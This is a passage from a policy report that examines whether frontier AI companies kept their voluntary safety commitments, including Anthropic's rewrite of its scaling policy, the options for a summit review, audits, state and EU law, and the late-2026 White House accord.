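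| Rivals are close, and some have weak safeguards | Don't develop or deploy | Don't train or deploy | No promise to delay |

The last row matters most because companies are under the most pressure to continue when the race is close. This is also the situation Anthropic had in mind. It argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. It could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to achieve, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

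The argument about careless rivals is serious, since a pause by one company might well achieve little. But every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause. Continuing is also in their commercial interest.

Anthropic did add some checks. It now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and its board and an internal oversight trust must approve a report if the decision to proceed relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. But the policy may put less pressure on the company. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who helped develop the idea of these policies, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, because they couldn't train a model without them. Anthropic now relies more on a published list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

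Outside opinion was divided. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It judged that being honest about constraints was better than retaining commitments the company wouldn't follow, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

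Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in other situations, a change that it says did not significantly alter the substance. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing", but a promise to consider something has the weakness that Stelling and colleagues found across the industry. Anthropic has also changed its threshold for automated AI research twice, and published its reasons each time.

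### Did the rewrite break the Seoul promise?

The Seoul text, archived in AGORA, supports two answers. One clause lets the signatories' approaches evolve, and it covers paragraphs I to VIII, including paragraph IV's promise to halt. On a literal reading, Anthropic was free to revise that promise as long as it explained the change publicly. It did so by publishing the new policy, a list of changes and a long explanation.

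However, the signatories promised in paragraph VI to "adhere to the commitments outlined in I-V". Paragraph IV is therefore both an approach that may evolve and a commitment that companies must follow. A company's right to change how it keeps a promise doesn't normally include a right to drop it, and the promise to halt has no exception for careless competitors. If a company could cancel that promise by publishing an explanation, the promise wouldn't be binding.

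The second reading seems closer to what a government would have thought it was getting in 2024. Even so, the rewrite is better described as advance notice of a possible breach than as a proven one. Anthropic has announced that in a close race it might develop or deploy a model that the Seoul promise would rule out. It would break the promise in practice only if it did so, and when it published the rewrite it wrote that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen. A breach would also be hard to prove because signatories may define their thresholds using any "relevant risk factors", so a company could try to count only the risk it adds to what its competitors already create.

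The duty to give reasons applies on either reading, so a company that weakened its framework without explanation would be easier to fault. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Anthropic's rewrite drew far more criticism than those changes did, but Anthropic did better at giving reasons.

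## Who could verify the promises, and how could a summit review them?

No single method could check all the promises. Companies can omit whatever they like from their own reports. Outside auditors can see much more, but the company being audited usually hires them. AI safety institutes mostly test models, which reveals little about how companies behave, and regulators can enforce only what is in the law. A summit could still combine these sources to review a few precise promises. The Swiss government's outline for the next summit, in June 2027, doesn't mention such a review.

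### What the summits did with earlier promises

The Seoul signatories' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, so Paris was the natural place to check them. The summit's final statement covered the commitments in half a sentence, in which the signing governments "note the voluntary commitments launched there", meaning at Bletchley Park and Seoul. It did not list which companies had published a framework. The United States and Britain did not sign the statement, although Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit.

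A year later, at the New Delhi summit, AI companies promised in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments to share anonymized statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. Neither promise follows up on the Seoul promises about thresholds and halting. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticized the summit's declaration for setting out principles without accountability mechanisms. It called for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance to supply those mechanisms, with measurable indicators.

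Switzerland, the next host, hasn't announced a review of the promises but could still add one. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the two priorities as prosperity and trustworthy use. It says the plan is open to new developments and promises public consultations before the summit. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), an early consultation report, found that participants wanted a few practical results and a credible way to follow up on them.

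The *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, is one product of the summits that does carry over from year to year. Its November 2025 update cites Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, which brings the study to governments' attention. But the report summarizes research and does not grade companies.

### Four ways to check

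| Who checks | What they see | Who pays | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, in a standard public report | Everything, but it chooses what to publish | The company | Failures it leaves out |
| An independent reviewer with inside access | Documents, staff and systems, as far as the contract allows | Usually the company | Anything outside the contract |
| An AI safety institute | The model, sometimes before release | Taxpayers | Internal decisions and security |
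| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxpayers, plus the company's own legal costs | Promises that are not legal duties |

The best-developed standardized reporting system is the G7's Hiroshima AI Process framework, which the OECD has run since February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire on matters such as risk assessment, security and incident handling, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organizations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. Common questions make companies easier to compare and omissions easier to notice. But the OECD doesn't audit the answers, so they are still the companies' own accounts. The questionnaire also follows the G7 code, so someone would have to match each answer to the wording of the White House or Seoul commitments.

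Aidan Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, propose that an outside party assess whether a company follows its own framework. That is the hardest question to answer from public documents. The researchers acknowledge that a review costs money, can damage a company's reputation and creates security risks, because more people see sensitive information. They also leave open how much of the result the company would publish, and a summit could make little use of a review that stayed secret.

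Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors state how far readers can rely on their conclusions. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest comes from a time-limited audit, and the highest from continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A summit could use such a scale to give a two-week review less weight than a year of inside access.

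By September 2026, several company leaders had come out in favor of some kind of outside check. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes four ideas:

- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so that they can check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments.
- OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives that would require leading developers to admit outside evaluators.
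- Elon Musk wants companies, including Chinese ones, to test each other's models before release.
- Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model.

Amodei's proposal fits the problem best because it is the only one of the four that explicitly addresses commitments. Musk's has a conflict of interest, since a rival gains from finding fault.

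FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, is a useful but demanding model for an AI standards body. It is funded mainly by fees and fines from its members, so no single firm can dismiss its examiner. But its authority comes from the law, which requires most brokers to join, and a government agency supervises it. An AI standards body that companies could leave at will would have much less power over them.

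Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wants measurement standards, a way to report failed checks and an obligation to fix what testers find. This is a fair warning about audits in general, but a summit review has the more modest purpose of telling governments which promises companies have kept. It could do that even if it didn't make the companies improve.

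### What the law already covers

Regulators have the strongest powers, and two US state laws now overlap with the Seoul commitments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, creates similar duties and an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

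These laws turn the Seoul promise that is easiest to check into a legal duty for the companies they cover, but they don't necessarily stop a company from weakening its framework. Under SB 53, a company that makes a major change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which is close to what the Seoul text allows. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit either.

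The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, test those models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some of what it receives will stay confidential. Mistral, for example, has published no safety framework, but it signed the EU's code of practice. The code requires developers of the riskiest models to give the Commission a framework, which they need not publish in full. The Commission may therefore have a framework from Mistral that outside graders have marked as missing.

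The United States has no equivalent federal law. In September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump still opposed one and that Congress was deadlocked. Voluntary promises therefore still matter most when a company is too small for the state laws to cover or has promised more than any law requires.

### Could AI safety institutes do the job?

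The institutes look like natural reviewers because they are public bodies with technical staff and already have some access. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test major new models before and after release. The UK institute also tests models before release, and in late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

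But an institute can't judge a company only by testing its models. It can measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, but that test doesn't show who can copy the model weights, whether managers ignored a warning, or what the company would have done if the result had been worse. To find out, the institute would have to examine internal records and interview staff, which is an auditor's work. The UK institute said at its launch that it was not a regulator.

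The Seoul signatories agreed that it should be possible to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the institutes are unusually well placed to do this. If a company reports that its model is below its threshold for biological risk, an institute that has tested the same model can confirm or dispute the claim, but only if the company has defined the threshold clearly enough for someone else to apply it.

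Confidentiality limits what an institute could tell a summit. The public often learns of a government test only from a short passage in the company's own report on the model. The rules for testing can also be secret, and without them outsiders can't tell what passing a test means. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalized in August a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it.

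An institute that relies on voluntary access also has a reason to judge companies leniently. If it publicly marks a company's commitment "not met", the company can refuse to share its next model, and the institute loses the access it needs to do its work.

Political control may be the harder problem, at least in the United States. When the Commerce Department renamed its institute in June 2025, it also told the institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That task would make the institute an awkward choice to judge American companies at an international summit. President Trump is not keen on inspection either. He signed an accord calling for outside auditors, but Duball reported that on the same day he told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

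A narrower role would avoid some of these problems. An institute could confirm a few facts, such as whether it tested a model before release and whether its results matched the company's published claims, and let someone else judge whether the company kept its commitments. The company would have to agree in advance to let the institute publish these facts.

### The arguments for and against a summit review

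The best evidence for a review comes from Seoul, where the deadline seems to have prompted many companies to publish their frameworks. A review at every summit would set a regular deadline. It would also give companies a reason to report on the same questions at the same time, which would make gaps easier to see.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). That summit is in November 2027, five months after Geneva. A review at Geneva could also help negotiators decide what to make binding, by showing which voluntary promises companies had kept.

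There is a serious risk that companies would respond to a review by promising less. Anthropic could be faulted for its late evaluation only because it had promised a specific interval. If a summit embarrasses the companies that made precise promises, the others will learn to stay vague. A review could reduce this risk by reporting "too vague to check" as a finding, so that companies are also faulted for vague promises. Even without any summit review, four leading developers weakened their promises to pause.

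Summit hosts have their own reasons to avoid reviewing companies' promises. They want chief executives to attend, and a government that hopes for investment from a company will be reluctant to publish that company's failures. Giving the review to a body outside the host government would help, though the host would still have to put the results on the program.

Other critics think voluntary promises are the wrong tool. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce AI's harms. On this view, a review could even do harm by making self-regulation look more rigorous than it is. It would also repeat work that regulators in California and Brussels now do with stronger powers. That overlap exists for safety frameworks at the largest American companies, but it is much smaller for a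 company like Samsung or for the promise to halt.

The review's scope would also matter. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, which records a discussion of what the 2027 summit could achieve, reports that participants wanted the summit's commitments to be grounded in human rights and wanted more attention to present harms such as biometric surveillance. Those harms deserve attention, but a first review that tried to cover everything would probably struggle with broad phrases, as the White House study's scorers did.

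### What one row of a review might look like

The following row is an illustration with an imaginary company. It concerns the most demanding Seoul promise.

| Seoul commitment | Evidence | Reviewer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the threshold | Company A's published threshold; its test results; an institute's results for the same model; the record of the decision to release, which Company A withheld | An independent auditor, using facts confirmed by an AI safety institute | Not verifiable |

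Suppose Company A then showed the auditor its records. If they showed that the model crossed the threshold, the safeguards were inadequate and the company released it anyway, the verdict would be "not met". If the company had halted instead, it would be "met". If the institute's tests confirmed that no model had come near the threshold, the promise to halt would be "not applicable", because the company had never had to decide whether to halt.

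That last verdict prevents a company from getting credit for restraint it never had to show. "Not verifiable" is just as important, because it avoids the ambiguity of a zero in the White House study. Reviewers should also publish which document was missing, so the company knows what to bring next time. If a company set its threshold too high for the promise ever to apply, the reviewer would need to say so separately.

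### The promises of late 2026

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and OpenAI's president signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the four layers of safeguards in the commitment. Each company will set up internal controls on its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an independent auditor or evaluator check this too, and have an independent board committee receive the reports.

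This improves on the White House commitments of 2023, which did not specify who would check them. It is less clear how much the companies will have to change. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised them.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on five deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. None has passed, so the last column below gives the verdict a reviewer would have to reach if a company released no further information.

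| Promise | Deadline | What would settle it | Verdict if the company stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | A description of the team and its powers | Not verifiable |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name and confirmation | Not verifiable |
| Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | The announcement | Not met |
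| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | The standards, or an auditor's confirmation | Not verifiable |
| Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The date of the meeting | Not verifiable |

The roadmap is the only promise a company would break by saying nothing, because the promise was to announce something. The board meeting is the weakest item because the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits companies only to "aim" to hold it by the end of January. A company that missed the date might not have broken its word.

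It is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but hiring one is only the start of an audit. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five deadlines concerns publishing their findings, and the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The companies could therefore meet every deadline and leave the public unable to tell whether the controls work. A summit could make the modest request that each auditor state publicly what it examined, what access it had and whether it found the controls working. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

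The Dumfries House Principles would be much harder to review. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published them on 4 December. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten, including that "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design".

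It isn't clear which companies to review. LaCasse calls companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI signatories, but Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the document has no list of signatories. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, describes people from the companies as participants in the drafting. A reviewer would have to mark every principle "not applicable" if no company signed, and most of them "not verifiable" if the companies did, since two reasonable people could disagree about what prudence requires.

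Ditchley would probably not regard this as a failure, because it did not intend the principles as regulation. Thesis9 argues that the principles are valuable because journalists and campaigners can quote them back at the companies. They could most easily quote one of the attached practical implications, that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most important decisions in areas such as health and justice. A reviewer could check whether such an appeal exists. But the hospital or court using the AI would normally have to provide it, and the companies that helped write the principles mostly supply the models.
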